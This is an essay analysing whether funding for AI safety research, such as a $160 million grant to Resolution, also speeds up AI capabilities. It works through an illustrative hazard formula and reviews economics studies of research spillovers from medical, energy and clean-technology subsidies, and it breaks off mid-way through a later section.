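# Capability spillovers from AI safety research and the effect of safety funding on overall safety

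## From a safety grant to a change in overall safety

AI safety research is meant to lower the chance or severity of harm from AI systems. Foundations, governments and AI developers fund it. Capability research, which attracts far more money, is meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. The two overlap because a technique devised to make a system safer can also make it more useful, or make its successor easier to build. In economics, a spillover is a benefit or harm that research causes outside the funded project, firm or field. A capability spillover from safety research is progress in what AI can do that the safety funder did not intend to fund.

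Spillovers are usually a reason to subsidise research, because a firm will do too little research if it also benefits rivals. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes this point about AI developers, whose safety research has high upfront costs and considerable spillovers. But capability gains from safety research can also spread to rivals, which is one reason safety funding may reduce the danger from AI less than proportionally. Other reasons are that part of a grant may replace money that would have arrived anyway, each additional researcher may find less than the last, and developers may use safer methods to move faster.

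### One grant and the terms it needs

In 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It is the funder's largest AI safety grant so far, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on how hiring goes and how much compute (processing power) the work needs. Resolution will spend the money on researchers, AI models that do part of the theoretical work, and small and medium-sized experiments, but not on large training runs. It also plans to pass a small part of the base on to other groups.

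Resolution works on alignment, the attempt to make AI systems free of dangerous aims and habits such as deception. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) lists alignment as one area of safety research alongside robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual situations), monitoring (spotting misuse or hidden behaviour) and systemic safety (reducing dangers in the institutions around a system). A grant to one area may do little for the others. Resolution also says that it may find evidence of why alignment is hard. That would be a real result, but it would lower the danger only if somebody acted on it.

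Suppose that Resolution builds software that lets AI models work through long proofs about training methods. A developer might use the same software to speed up its capability research. The work would then be dual-use research, which here means research that advances both safety and capabilities, whatever its stated purpose. (Elsewhere the term usually refers to civilian and military uses.) The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes policy, writes in *How to pace the US frontier* that "most research will probably be a mixture of safety and capabilities".

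To say whether the grant made anyone safer, one needs a quantity that it could change. Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a serious AI-caused harm occurs, given that none has occurred yet. Take a hazard of 1 percent a month, which the AI Futures Project offers as an example of a legal ceiling on the existential risk that a company may run. If it stayed there for a year, the chance of at least one such event would be about 11.4 percent. (Hendrycks and Mazeika use "hazard" differently, for a source of danger such as a toxic chemical in a plant.)

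Aggregate safety is safety across all developers and deployed systems, and the proportional fall in total hazard is a convenient measure of it. If three developers each contribute a third of the total hazard, and one of them halves its own contribution by adopting a method from Resolution, the total falls by only a sixth.

### Two meanings of a fixed share

Someone who says that safety should have "a fixed share", or that a given share of money yields a given share of safety, could be answering either of two unrelated questions.

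A funder may want to know whether adding 10 percent to existing safety research produces 10 percent more safety, meaning that hazard falls by 10 percent. This question about proportional returns concerns a single increase at one time, with the rest of the world largely unchanged.

A regulator may want to know whether reserving a constant fraction of all AI research for safety keeps risk down over the years. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring each American developer to use at least, for example, 25 percent of its compute for safety research and at least about 70 percent for serving outside customers. The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough to avoid great harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities.

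*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites two older commitments that sound similar. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of its compute to the alignment of superintelligent systems, and in 2024 Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A safety share can be a fraction of money, compute, staff or papers, and these two commitments use different totals. OpenAI's pledge covered the compute it had secured by that date, so it was a fixed amount, spread over four years, and would have become a smaller share of the company's compute as the company grew.

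In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so safety research with a constant 5 percent share gets twice as much compute after half a year. Capability research with a constant share doubles too. The effect on hazard then depends on how it responds when both grow together, which a single grant's effect cannot show. A constant share may hold hazard steady even if returns to a grant fall well short of proportional, provided that hazard responds no more strongly to capability research than to safety research.

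### The links in one line

The funder's question has a compact answer. For a grant equal to a fraction g of existing safety research,

proportional fall in hazard ≈ a × g × (p × ε − χ × η / k)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| g | Grant size | The grant as a fraction of existing safety research | 10% |
| a | Additionality | The part of the grant that becomes research that would not otherwise have happened | 0.7 |
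| ε | Safety elasticity | The percentage fall in hazard from one percent more safety research, while capabilities and developers' behaviour stay the same | 0.5 |
| p | Pass-through | The part of a potential safety gain that remains after developers adjust their behaviour | 0.8 |
| χ | Capability spillover rate | The units of ordinary capability research that one unit of safety research is worth in capability progress | 0.2 |
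| η | Capability elasticity | The percentage rise in hazard from one percent more capability research | 0.5 |
| k | Research ratio | Capability research divided by safety research | 10 |

The values in the last column illustrate how the parts fit together. Two of them, k and χ, have precedents, though these are also modelling assumptions. Gan starts from a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety research, so k is 10, and sets χ to 0.2 in the scenarios with spillovers. The AI Futures Project assumes that spending 25 percent of compute on safety advances capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research, which also implies a χ of 0.2.

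With these values, a grant worth 10 percent of existing safety research increases that research by 7 percent. The other 3 percent is lost to crowding out, in which a subsidy displaces other funding or research. Resolution could cause some of this through hiring. If it recruits a theorist from a university alignment group and the university leaves the post empty, the grant adds little research. Nearly all the work of a mathematician who had never worked on AI would be additional. Resolution's salaries, which it describes as well above nonprofit and academic norms, may draw more people into the field from outside AI, but they also mean fewer researchers per dollar.

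With a safety elasticity of 0.5, 7 percent more research lowers hazard by 3.5 percent if nobody changes their behavior, but developers probably will. A company with a better monitoring tool may release its next system a month earlier or let it act with less supervision. At a pass-through of 0.8, such responses cancel a fifth of the reduction, leaving 2.8 percent. Pass-through can also be zero, or negative if developers take on more risk than the new method removed.

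Spillovers offset part of that 2.8 percent fall in hazard. Capability research is ten times as large as safety research in this example, so 7 percent of safety research equals 0.7 percent of capability research. A fifth of that spills over, which in effect adds 0.14 percent to capability research and, with η at 0.5, raises hazard by 0.07 percent. The net fall in hazard is about 2.7 percent, compared with 10 percent under proportional returns. If hazard starts at 1 percent a month, the chance of a serious harm within a year falls from 11.4 to 11.1 percent.

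Almost all of the shortfall in this example comes from additionality, pass-through and the safety elasticity. The spillover loss is a fortieth of the direct gain. Additionality (a) is outside the brackets because money that replaces other money adds no safety and causes no spillover. A low a therefore shrinks the effect of a grant without changing its sign. The sign depends on the terms inside the brackets. With the other terms held fixed, the grant does harm if χ exceeds a break-even value.

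### Where the approximation holds

The spillover loss is small here because k is large. Under the minimums that the AI Futures Project proposes, a company would spend 25 percent of its compute on safety and only 5 percent on capability research, so k would be 0.2. Spillovers from safety work would then contribute as much to capability progress as all the capability research the company still did, so one should divide by k + χ instead of k to include existing spillovers in the capability effort. (This barely matters at k = 10, where the divisor changes from 10 to 10.2.) With the other illustrative values unchanged, the loss would be 1.75 percent of hazard, against the same gain of 2.8 percent.

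The formula is also a first-order approximation, which extends the effect of a very small grant in a straight line. It suits sums such as the $7.5 million that OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits to The Alignment Project, a fund for research outside the large developers. For a grant as large as all existing safety research, the formula gives a 27 percent fall in hazard, but the exact figure is about 19 percent if the elasticities in the table stay constant as funding grows. For a grant four times as large, the formula gives a fall of 109 percent, which is impossible.

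Whether Resolution's $160 million counts as small depends on g, which is hard to estimate. The grant equals about 46 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, and at most 16 percent of the more than $1 billion that it expects to commit in 2026. These totals leave out spending by other foundations, governments and developers' own safety teams, and Resolution will presumably take more than a year to spend the money. g would be 10 percent if worldwide spending on safety research came to $1.6 billion over the period in which Resolution spends the grant.

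Timing also matters, because research lowers hazard by adding to what people know. Gan models this knowledge as a stock that safety research builds up and that scales down every later hazard, so an earlier result lowers hazard for longer. The one-line formula omits timing and compares hazard with and without the grant once the research has had its effect.

### Which terms are in dispute

The difficulty with g and k is mostly in deciding which projects belong to safety research and whether to count them in dollars, chips or people. Informed people have substantive disagreements about the other five.

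Additionality and pass-through are hard to estimate because they depend on what other funders and developers would have done without the grant, which nobody observes. The safety elasticity, ε, is even harder to estimate because there is no series of AI catastrophes from which to estimate a hazard. Any value for ε therefore rests on judgment or on a proxy for safety. Scores on safety tests are the obvious proxy, but *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that developers can present progress in capabilities as progress in safety by reporting scores that rise with both. It recommends that new safety evaluations state how strongly their results correlate with general capabilities.

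The spillover rate χ surely differs from project to project. A proof about the limits of a training method and a technique that makes a chatbot follow instructions better are both safety research, but there is no reason to expect them to have the same χ. A field-wide average may therefore be a poor guide to any particular grant.

Even a constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), the hazard rate rises with the level of technology and falls as society gives up consumption for safety, each with a fixed exponent. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2* critiques an earlier version of the paper, which had a similar equation. It calls that equation a "vast simplification" but allows that the equation may turn out roughly right.

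The dispute over η is also about whether a short-term rise in hazard increases total risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that better technology can raise hazard at a given moment, but argue that faster progress may still lower the total risk over all time, because a civilisation that moves quickly spends less time in each dangerous state and a richer one will pay more for safety. Their revised paper (2025) concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. On that view, a capability spillover could raise hazard next year and still be harmless, or even useful, in the long run. However, their 2024 argument is mainly about speeding up all technology at once, and they note that advancing some technologies without the others can raise total risk.

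## How evaluations of research subsidies measure spillovers between fields

Additionality and the capability spillover rate both compare a world with a grant to a world without it. Economists have estimated such differences for government research subsidies for decades. They ask how much extra research a subsidy caused, how much extra output (patents, drugs or sales) resulted, and how the subsidy affected firms and fields that received no money.

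A subsidy's effects on people other than its recipients are the hardest to establish. There are plenty of success stories, such as vertical farming, which builds on technologies that NASA developed in the 1990s for growing plants in space (Dyevre 2024). But many people regard such cases as cherry-picked, and a list of successes can't be used to calculate spillovers per dollar because it leaves out the grants that produced none.

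### What a grant adds

Comparing firms that received grants with firms that did not overstates a programme's effect if the programme picks firms that would have done well anyway. Howell (2019) avoided this problem by using a regression discontinuity design to evaluate the Small Business Innovation Research programme, through which the US Department of Energy gives research grants to small firms. Officials rank the applicants and fund them down to a cut-off. Using applications from 1995 to 2013, Howell compared firms on either side of the cut-off. Firms just above and just below it should be nearly alike on average, so a later difference between them is probably an effect of the grant.

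When the outcome is research spending, the comparison estimates additionality. If winners of a $1 million grant spend $700,000 more on research than near-winners do, a is 0.7, and the other $300,000 replaced money that the firms would have found elsewhere. Many evaluators count patents instead, because patents are public. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the Department of Energy's programme. Their *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* cites an earlier estimate by Howell of one extra patent for every $150,000 to $1.5 million invested in a firm.

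Howell's design deals with selection but not spillovers. Suppose a grant leads the winner to file two extra patents, and the runner-up learns enough from the winner's results to file one. Comparing the two firms shows a gain of one patent, when the true gain is three. If the runner-up instead drops a project that would have led to one patent because the winner got there first, the comparison shows a gain of three when the true gain is one. Firms that never applied may also gain or lose, but the comparison leaves them out.

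Hiring distorts the comparison in a similar way. If the winner uses its grant to recruit the runner-up's best engineer, the winner does more research and the runner-up does less, so the gap between them widens by twice the amount of work that moved. Comparing Resolution with a university group that lost a theorist to it would make the grant look productive even if total research had stayed the same.

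### Placing firms in a technology space

Measuring spillovers requires some idea of which firms a piece of research could reach. In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) describe a standard method that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen introduced in 2013. The method builds on a measure of proximity that Adam Jaffe published in 1986.

The method starts with patents, which the US patent office sorts into technology classes (426 of them in this data). The share of a firm's patents in each class gives the firm a position in "technology space". If x₁, x₂ and so on are firm X's shares, and y₁, y₂ and so on are firm Y's, then

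proximity = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) / (√(x₁² + x₂² + …) × √(y₁² + y₂² + …))

The result is 1 if the two firms have identical shares and 0 if they have no class in common.

Suppose X has 80 percent of its patents in batteries and 20 percent in motors, while Y has half in batteries and half in sensors. Only batteries appear in both lists, so the numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The denominator is √0.68 × √0.5, or about 0.58, which makes the proximity 0.69. If Y has a research stock of $100 million (roughly, its accumulated spending on research and development, or R&D), it adds $69 million to the pool of outside knowledge X can draw on. X's whole pool is the sum of these weighted stocks across all other firms.

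However, Y may also compete with X for customers. A competitor's research can hurt a firm by taking its sales, which economists call business stealing, and an estimate that ignores this will mix the harm with the benefit of new knowledge. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen therefore computed a second proximity from the industries in which firms sell. If X sells only car batteries, and Y earns a quarter of its revenue from car batteries and the rest from medical sensors, the same formula gives 0.32, so Y adds $32 million to X's pool of rival research.

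Some pairs of firms share technology but few customers, and others share customers but little technology. With enough such pairs, a regression can estimate the effect of each pool while holding the other fixed. In the data that Lucking and colleagues use, a knowledge pool 10 percent larger goes with about 2.3 percent more sales from the same labour, capital and research, and with a market value about 3 percent higher relative to the firm's capital. A rival pool 10 percent larger goes with a market value 0.8 percent lower and has no detectable effect on productivity. Firms also do slightly more research when their rivals do. Here a 10 percent larger rival pool goes with about 0.5 percent more R&D relative to sales. (The text of the paper gives 5.4 percent, but its coefficient of 0.054 implies a tenth of that.)

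These associations could arise without any spillover. If demand for batteries surges, battery makers may all do more research and sell more. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen addressed this by using changes in federal and state tax credits for research, and Lucking and colleagues did the same with newer data. When a state raises its credit, research becomes cheaper for firms with laboratories there, so they do more of it. X's knowledge pool then grows for a reason that has little to do with demand for X's products. With this method, the effect on productivity is somewhat larger, but the effect on market value falls by two-thirds. Lucking and colleagues suspect that good news about a whole sector had raised both its share prices and its research.

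Jaffe's measure misses spillovers between firms that patent in entirely different fields. A firm with patents only in batteries and a firm with patents only in motors have a proximity of zero, however much they learn from each other. If someone sorted AI papers into a safety class and a capability class and applied the same formula, the measured spillovers between specialists in one and specialists in the other would be zero by definition.

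Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen also proposed a version that treats patent classes as partly related if they often occur together within firms. If batteries and motors have an overlap of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (no firm patents in both) to 1, the two specialists get a proximity of 0.4 instead of zero. Switching to this version raises both estimated effects on market value by roughly 60 percent. The estimated size of spillovers therefore depends a good deal on how one defines fields and how closely related one assumes they are. Overlap within firms is also an imperfect sign of learning, since a firm may hold patents in two classes only because its product needs both.

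### Social and private returns

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen applied the method to 705 listed US firms, using data from the early 1980s to 2001. They found that knowledge spillovers outweighed business stealing and that gross social returns to research were at least twice the private returns. The private return is what additional research adds to the firm's own output, and the social return is what it adds to the output of all firms together. Their estimates were 55.0 percent for the social return and 20.7 percent for the private return.

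Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, extended the data to 2015 and the sample to 1,985 firms. The social return became 57.7 percent and the private return 13.6 percent. In round numbers, the ratio of social to private returns rose from 3 to 4. The calculation is short:

social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%

private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%

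The multiplier, 2.345, is the median firm's output divided by its research stock. A firm's output rises by 0.015 percent when its own research grows by one percent, and by 0.231 percent when its knowledge pool grows by one percent. The last number, 0.086, is the percentage by which a firm's market value falls when its rivals' research grows by one percent. The calculation assumes that half of that fall reflects lost output and half reflects lower prices.

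On these figures, about three-quarters of the private return comes from taking business from rivals. Without those gains, the private return would be only 3.5 percent. The social return excludes them because they benefit the firm but not society as a whole.

The rise in the ratio from 3 to 4 compares two different samples, so it doesn't show that spillovers grew after 2001. The newer sample has many more small and medium-sized firms, and the ratio rose mainly because the estimated effect of a firm's own research on its output fell from 0.043 to 0.015. Lucking and colleagues also tracked returns over time within the newer sample, using aggregate figures for US output and research. Between 1985 and 2015, the social return fell from 64 to 61 percent and the private return rose from 15 to 18 percent. On those figures the ratio fell, if anything, from about 4.3 to 3.4.

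The calculation also treats all firms as having the same sales, research stock and links to other firms. Some of the underlying estimates are sensitive to investor sentiment. Between 1995 and 2004, the estimated effect of the knowledge pool on market value was 48 percent larger than in the late 1980s, while its effect on productivity barely changed. Lucking and colleagues attribute the increase to enthusiasm for research-heavy firms around the dot-com boom. Estimates of spillovers between AI developers based on their current valuations would have the same problem.

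### Medical grants and other diseases

A social return four times the private return is a strong argument for subsidising research in general, but it does not show which fields a particular grant helped. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) came closer to showing this by tracing grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to patents. It linked 153,076 grants from 1980 to 2005 to the scientific articles that acknowledge them, and then to patents granted up to 2012 that cite those articles. A patent on heart stents that cites work paid for by a diabetes grant counts as a result of diabetes funding. The researchers did not have to guess in advance which disease would benefit or how many years it would take.

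Patent citations capture far more of a grant's influence than the patents that its recipients file. According to a summary by SSTI, a US innovation policy organisation, a related study of 365,380 NIH grants found that only 8.4 percent led directly to a patent, while about 30.8 percent produced research that private-sector patents cited.

Promising areas of medicine tend to attract public and private money at the same time, so a correlation between grants and patents is weak evidence that grants lead to patents. Azoulay and colleagues needed differences in funding that were unrelated to promise, and they found them in the NIH's funding rules. Committees organised by scientific topic rank the applications. Each institute, which usually covers a disease area, then funds the applications assigned to it in order of those rankings until its budget runs out. Whether an application near the cut-off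 gets funded is nearly random.

Suppose five cancer applications on cell signalling and five on tumour physiology fall near the funding cut-off, each requesting $2 million. If luck alone decided which were funded, each topic could expect $5 million, half of what its applicants requested. If the institute funds two of the cell-signalling applications and three of the tumour-physiology ones, cell signalling has a windfall of minus $1 million and tumour physiology a windfall of plus $1 million. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific topic and year, using the 25 applications on either side of each cut-off. A combination's past and future windfalls did not predict its current funding, as one would expect if windfalls were due to luck.

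An additional $10 million led to 2.7 more private-sector patents, or one for every two to three grants. The standard error is 1.4, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to more than five. A simpler regression, which uses all differences in funding and controls for the quality of applications, gives an estimate of 3.6 patents with a smaller standard error, but it is more vulnerable to bias.

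The figure of 2.7 also serves as a test of crowding out, because it covers all private patents that draw on similar science, whether or not they cite NIH-funded work. If public money had merely replaced company research, the total number of such patents would not have risen. In fact it rose by slightly more than the 2.3 patents per $10 million that do cite NIH-funded work. Either there was little crowding out or something else made up for it, for example NIH-trained scientists who went to work for companies. (This is a weaker result than an estimate of a, since it concerns patents and says nothing about how many research dollars companies withdrew.)

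The same $10 million produced 1.4 more patents for the funded disease and 2.2 more for other diseases. These are separate estimates, so they do not add up to 2.7. The simpler regression gives 2.7 and 2.3, which suggests that about half of the benefit went to other diseases. Azoulay and colleagues point out that much of the science is relevant to several diseases at once. For example, the National Cancer Institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that later helps people working on tissue regeneration or ageing.

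The half share is for all other diseases combined, and the sample covers 17 institutes. If the 2.2 patents were divided evenly among the other 16, each would receive about 0.14, a tenth of what the funded disease receives. Like this last figure, the capability spillover rate, χ, measures spillover from one field to one other. But spillovers are surely uneven, and the rate between two fields as close as safety and capability research may be well above a tenth.

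### Energy grants without a citation trail

Citations miss ideas that spread through conversations, products or people who change jobs. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studies the Department of Energy's small-business grants and measures spillovers without using citations. The National Academies describe an earlier version of the work in detail.

The department requests proposals on about 60 topics each year. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each topic with the abstracts of patents in more than 10,000 narrow technology classes. If a topic shares many words with the patents in one class, and those words are rare elsewhere, the department probably wanted to encourage inventions in that class. Researchers can then count later patents in the class by anyone, including firms with no visible connection to a grant recipient.

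The department might choose technologies that were about to advance quickly anyway, so Myers and Lanahan used chance differences in funding created by state programmes that automatically top up federal grants to local firms. Two technologies may receive the same amount from the federal government, but one gets more in total because its grant recipients happen to be in states with such a programme. The states mostly wanted to support young companies and did not select particular projects.

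The earlier version gives the following numbers of additional patents by others in the United States for each additional patent by grant recipients. A strict match counts only patents in the classes most similar to a grant's topic, and a loose match also counts patents in less similar classes.

| Who produced the patents | Strict match | Medium match | Loose match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others in the recipients' cities | −0.35 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
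| Others elsewhere in the recipients' states | 1.21 | 2.43 | 2.82 |
| Inventors in the rest of the country | −0.57 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| All of these together | 0.51 | 1.82 | 2.53 |

(The rows do not add up because they come from separate regressions.)

Inventors in other states produced fewer patents in the technologies that the department supported, perhaps because they expected to lose to the subsidised firms. An evaluation that covered only the subsidised firms' own states would therefore have overestimated the total effect. An AI safety grant could displace work in the same way if a group on another continent dropped a project after hearing that a much richer organisation had started it.

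The estimated cost of an invention also depends on how strict the match is. With a loose match and all US patents included, the programme spent about $300,000 per additional patent. With a strict match, it spent $2.3 million. An invention of the kind the department had asked for therefore cost much more than an invention of any kind. This difference could matter more to a safety funder than the total, since progress outside the target may not be safety progress at all.

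In the published paper, Myers and Lanahan estimate that others produce three more patents for every patent by a grant recipient. Sixty percent of these spillovers, or 1.8 patents, occur within the United States, which is well inside the earlier range. The other 1.2 occur abroad. Many of the spillovers are in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. *Nurturing America’s Seed Fund*, in Issues in Science and Technology, repeated the estimate in the summer of 2026 as evidence that the programme does more than help individual firms. In *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs*, Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) want future evaluations to examine what is invented as well as who invents it.

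### Applying these methods to AI safety

All of these studies count an additional patent or dollar of output as a gain. That is usually reasonable for drugs and batteries, although Azoulay and colleagues are cautious about drugs. They calculate that $10 million of NIH funding leads to about $23 million in drug sales, but decline to turn this into a rate of return, partly because sales reflect a drug's value to its maker rather than to society. With AI, it is unclear whether the additional output is a gain or a loss. Suppose that work on making models follow instructions leads to a cheaper way of training them. Patents and citations might show that the knowledge reached capability researchers, but not whether its use there was beneficial, and the methods above would record a benefit even if hazard had increased.

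Patents would also cover little AI research, because developers and academics mostly publish papers, release code and model weights, or keep their methods secret. Citations between papers would cover more. However, a company that uses a published alignment technique to train its next model doesn't have to cite anyone, and some of the most important spillovers probably happen this way.

Myers and Lanahan's approach looks more promising because it needs no citations. One could compare a safety funder's calls for proposals with the abstracts of later papers to see which areas grew after the money arrived. Some of the apparent growth might only be a change in wording, since researchers may describe existing work in the funder's terms. Azoulay and colleagues similarly worried that more money broadens what counts as a research area, so that more patents seem to belong to it. They repeated their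 analysis with keywords that had stayed the same in each area over the whole period. The estimated effects became slightly smaller and less precise, but did not disappear.

Another obstacle is that spillovers can take years to show up in patent citations. Only about 20 percent of the NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced research that a patent cited within ten years. For grants from the early 1990s, the share was approaching 40 percent. AI research moves faster than drug development, but a funder worried about the next few years cannot wait even a third of that time to find out what its funding led to.

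No study of AI safety grants appears to have followed the money into capability research and used chance differences in funding to isolate its effect. The structure of the field makes such a study difficult. Azoulay and colleagues had data from 17 institutes and 624 committees, with a funding cut-off for each institute in each year. A single large award such as Resolution's has no group of near-winners to compare it with.

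A competitive fund could do better if it scored its applicants and kept the scores of those it narrowly rejected. Evaluators could later estimate *a* by comparing research spending on either side of the cut-off. They could also look for research areas that received windfalls and see what happened in the others. Because χ compares the capability progress from safety research with that from capability research, estimating it would still require the same kind of evidence about capability research. Developers pay for most capability research out of internal budgets, which have no public rankings or cut-offs and few published accounts.

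## What a subsidy is worth when its spillovers may do harm

A safety funder has to decide what capability progress is worth to society before counting spillovers as a benefit. If that progress does more harm than good, a safety grant with large spillovers may be worth less than one with none.

### Adding up benefits and harms

The external value of research is its value to everyone except the organisation that does it. For a field that receives funding, this is the field's own external benefit plus, for every other field, the spillover into that field times the social value of progress there:

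external value of field 1 = b₁ + s₁₂ × v₂ + s₁₃ × v₃ + …

One extra unit of funding produces progress in field 1, which benefits outsiders by b₁. It also produces s₁₂ units of progress in field 2, each worth v₂ to society, and so on for the other fields. As long as these changes are small, the total effect is the sum of these effects.

Suppose a unit of progress is what $1 million of ordinary research achieves in a field. A $1 million virology grant brings patients $2 million in better treatments. It also yields half a unit of progress in vaccine design, worth $3 million a unit, and a tenth of a unit of progress in biological weapons, worth minus $40 million a unit. The grant's total value, in millions of dollars, is 2 + 1.5 − 4, or minus 0.5. An evaluator who valued progress in weapons at the same $3 million a unit as vaccines would get plus $3.8 million.

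When some spillovers have negative value, several of the usual conclusions about subsidies reverse. Larger spillovers can make a grant worse, so a count of the patents or papers it led to is useful only if their fields are known. Publishing results widely, which normally raises the value of research, may lower it. Crowding out can be good if it displaces capability research, as when Resolution hires an engineer from a team that trains larger models.

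External values also matter more than private ones for comparing fields. Dechezleprêtre, Martin and Mohnen (2013), in *Knowledge spillovers from clean and dirty technologies*, point out that firms move money to whatever research pays best, so private returns to different kinds of research should already be equal at the margin. Shifting a dollar between fields then changes the total benefit to society only if their external values differ.

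### Research allocation in a network

Spillovers continue beyond the first field they reach. Better chips lead to better computers, which engineers use to design better chips. The value of progress in one field should therefore include its later effects on all the others.

Liu and Ma (2021), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, calculate these effects for a whole economy. Their model has a fixed number of scientists, and those in each field draw on the knowledge of every field. The links between fields can be stronger in one direction than the other, unlike Jaffe's proximity measure, which is the same in both directions. For example, makers of consumer gadgets may rely heavily on chip research while chip makers learn little from gadgets. In patent data, Liu and Ma find that a field's output responds to earlier inventions in the fields it draws on, but not to those in the fields that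 draw on it.

The best share of scientists for a field turns out to be a weighted average of two quantities. One is the field's direct value to consumers, as a share of the total. The other is the average reliance of all scientists on that field's knowledge, which has the weight

d = λ / (ρ + λ)

where ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future and λ is the speed at which new research adds to knowledge. A patient planner has a d close to 1.

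Take an economy with only chips and gadgets. Consumers get 10 percent of their direct value from chips and 90 percent from gadgets. Chip research draws 90 percent on chip knowledge and 10 percent on gadget knowledge, and gadget research draws equally on both. If c is the share of scientists who work on chips, the best value of c satisfies

c = (1 − d) × 0.1 + d × (0.9c + 0.5(1 − c))

When d is 0.5, c is 37.5 percent, nearly four times the direct value of chips to consumers. When d is 0.9, c is 72 percent. A planner who placed no value on the future would choose a c of 10 percent, and an infinitely patient planner would choose 83 percent.

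Ignoring spillovers would substantially reduce welfare in this economy. If d is 0.5 and only 10 percent of scientists work on chips, moving to the best allocation is worth as much as a permanent 31 percent rise in consumption, assuming productivity rises in proportion to knowledge. Liu and Ma apply the same method to more than 36 million patents and estimate a potential gain of about 8 percent for the United States. Medical science, computing and semiconductors are among the most central fields.

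Liu and Ma's model can't include a harmful field, because its consumer weights also determine how production workers are divided among fields, and a field can't have a negative number of workers. But we can still put a negative weight into the equation. Suppose safety research has a direct value of 1.5 and capability research has a direct value of −0.5, so that the two still add up to 1. Suppose also that 10 percent of the knowledge capability research draws on comes from safety research, while 40 percent of the knowledge safety research draws on comes from capability research, because safety researchers need capable models to study. The total weight on capability research is then −0.07 when d is 0.5 and +0.56 when d is 0.9.

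So a field that does direct harm can have positive value overall if enough later safety research depends on it. But this is a weak argument for funding capability research, because the model omits the possibility of a catastrophe that cuts off the later benefits, and because developers supply capable models without a safety funder's help. Liu and Ma similarly conclude that countries should put fewer of their own scientists into central fields if they get much of their knowledge from abroad.

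Another problem with the negative weight is that the planner would want to cut capability research towards zero, and welfare would rise without limit, because knowledge in a neglected field shrinks in this model. Real AI methods remain available after researchers stop working on them, so a harmful spillover is harder to undo than the model implies.

### Clean and dirty technology

Climate policy is the best-studied case in which progress in one field may be harmful while progress in a neighbouring field helps. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled an economy that produces goods from clean and dirty inputs and can direct research towards either. They found that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a research subsidy, because a tax alone would have to be excessively high to both reduce pollution and redirect research. If clean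 inputs can replace dirty ones easily enough, these measures need only be temporary. Delaying the switch to clean inputs lengthens the period of slow growth that comes with it.

Evidence from the car industry fits this account. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion and colleagues found in patent data from 80 countries that firms develop more clean technology and less dirty technology when tax-inclusive fuel prices are higher. Firms also tend to keep developing the kind of technology that they and those around them have worked on before, so a push in one direction can have lasting effects.

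A tax can also stop a spillover from being harmful. Imagine an invention that lets a factory earn an extra $50 an hour while doing $80 of damage to its neighbours. Without a tax, the factory uses it and society loses $30 an hour. A tax of $80 an hour makes the invention unprofitable, so the factory doesn't use it and society loses nothing. If a later invention raises the gain to $100, the factory pays the tax and society is $20 better off. When users pay for all the harm they do, progress in a dirty technology is at worst useless, and the usual practice of counting every spillover as a benefit is roughly right again.

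Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared the spillovers from clean and dirty research, using about three million citations to more than a million inventions from 1950 to 2005. With other characteristics held equal, clean inventions such as solar panels and electric cars received 43 percent more citations than dirty ones. The gap was 49 percent in electricity and 35 percent in transport. Since inventors in some fields may cite more, the researchers also ranked inventions using Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives a citation more weight if it comes from a patent that has many citations and cites few others. Clean inventions also ranked higher by this measure.

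These results strengthen the case for subsidising clean research. Acemoglu and colleagues recommended subsidising only clean research, but according to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, that recommendation depended on assuming that patents last for a single period. If patents last longer, larger spillovers from clean technology can justify much the same policy.

However, new technologies in general may have this advantage. It shrinks by 14 percent after controlling for a technology's age, and inventions in information technology, nanotechnology and robotics have even larger spillovers than clean ones. A subsidy that draws researchers away from petrol engines might therefore speed up growth, but one that draws them away from computing is less likely to. The headline figure of 43 percent also does not distinguish between citations from helpful and harmful inventions. If a petrol engine patent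 cites a battery patent, the citation adds to the measured advantage of clean technology, even if the engine does more harm than good.

### When a harmful technology deserves more research

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, shows that it is not always best for researchers to abandon a technology once they discover that it is harmful. In his model, scientists divide their time between two competing technologies, A and B, each of which can advance by one step in each of two periods. If a technology is harmful, using it causes the same harm however advanced it is, and this harm is greater than the value of one step but smaller than the value of two.

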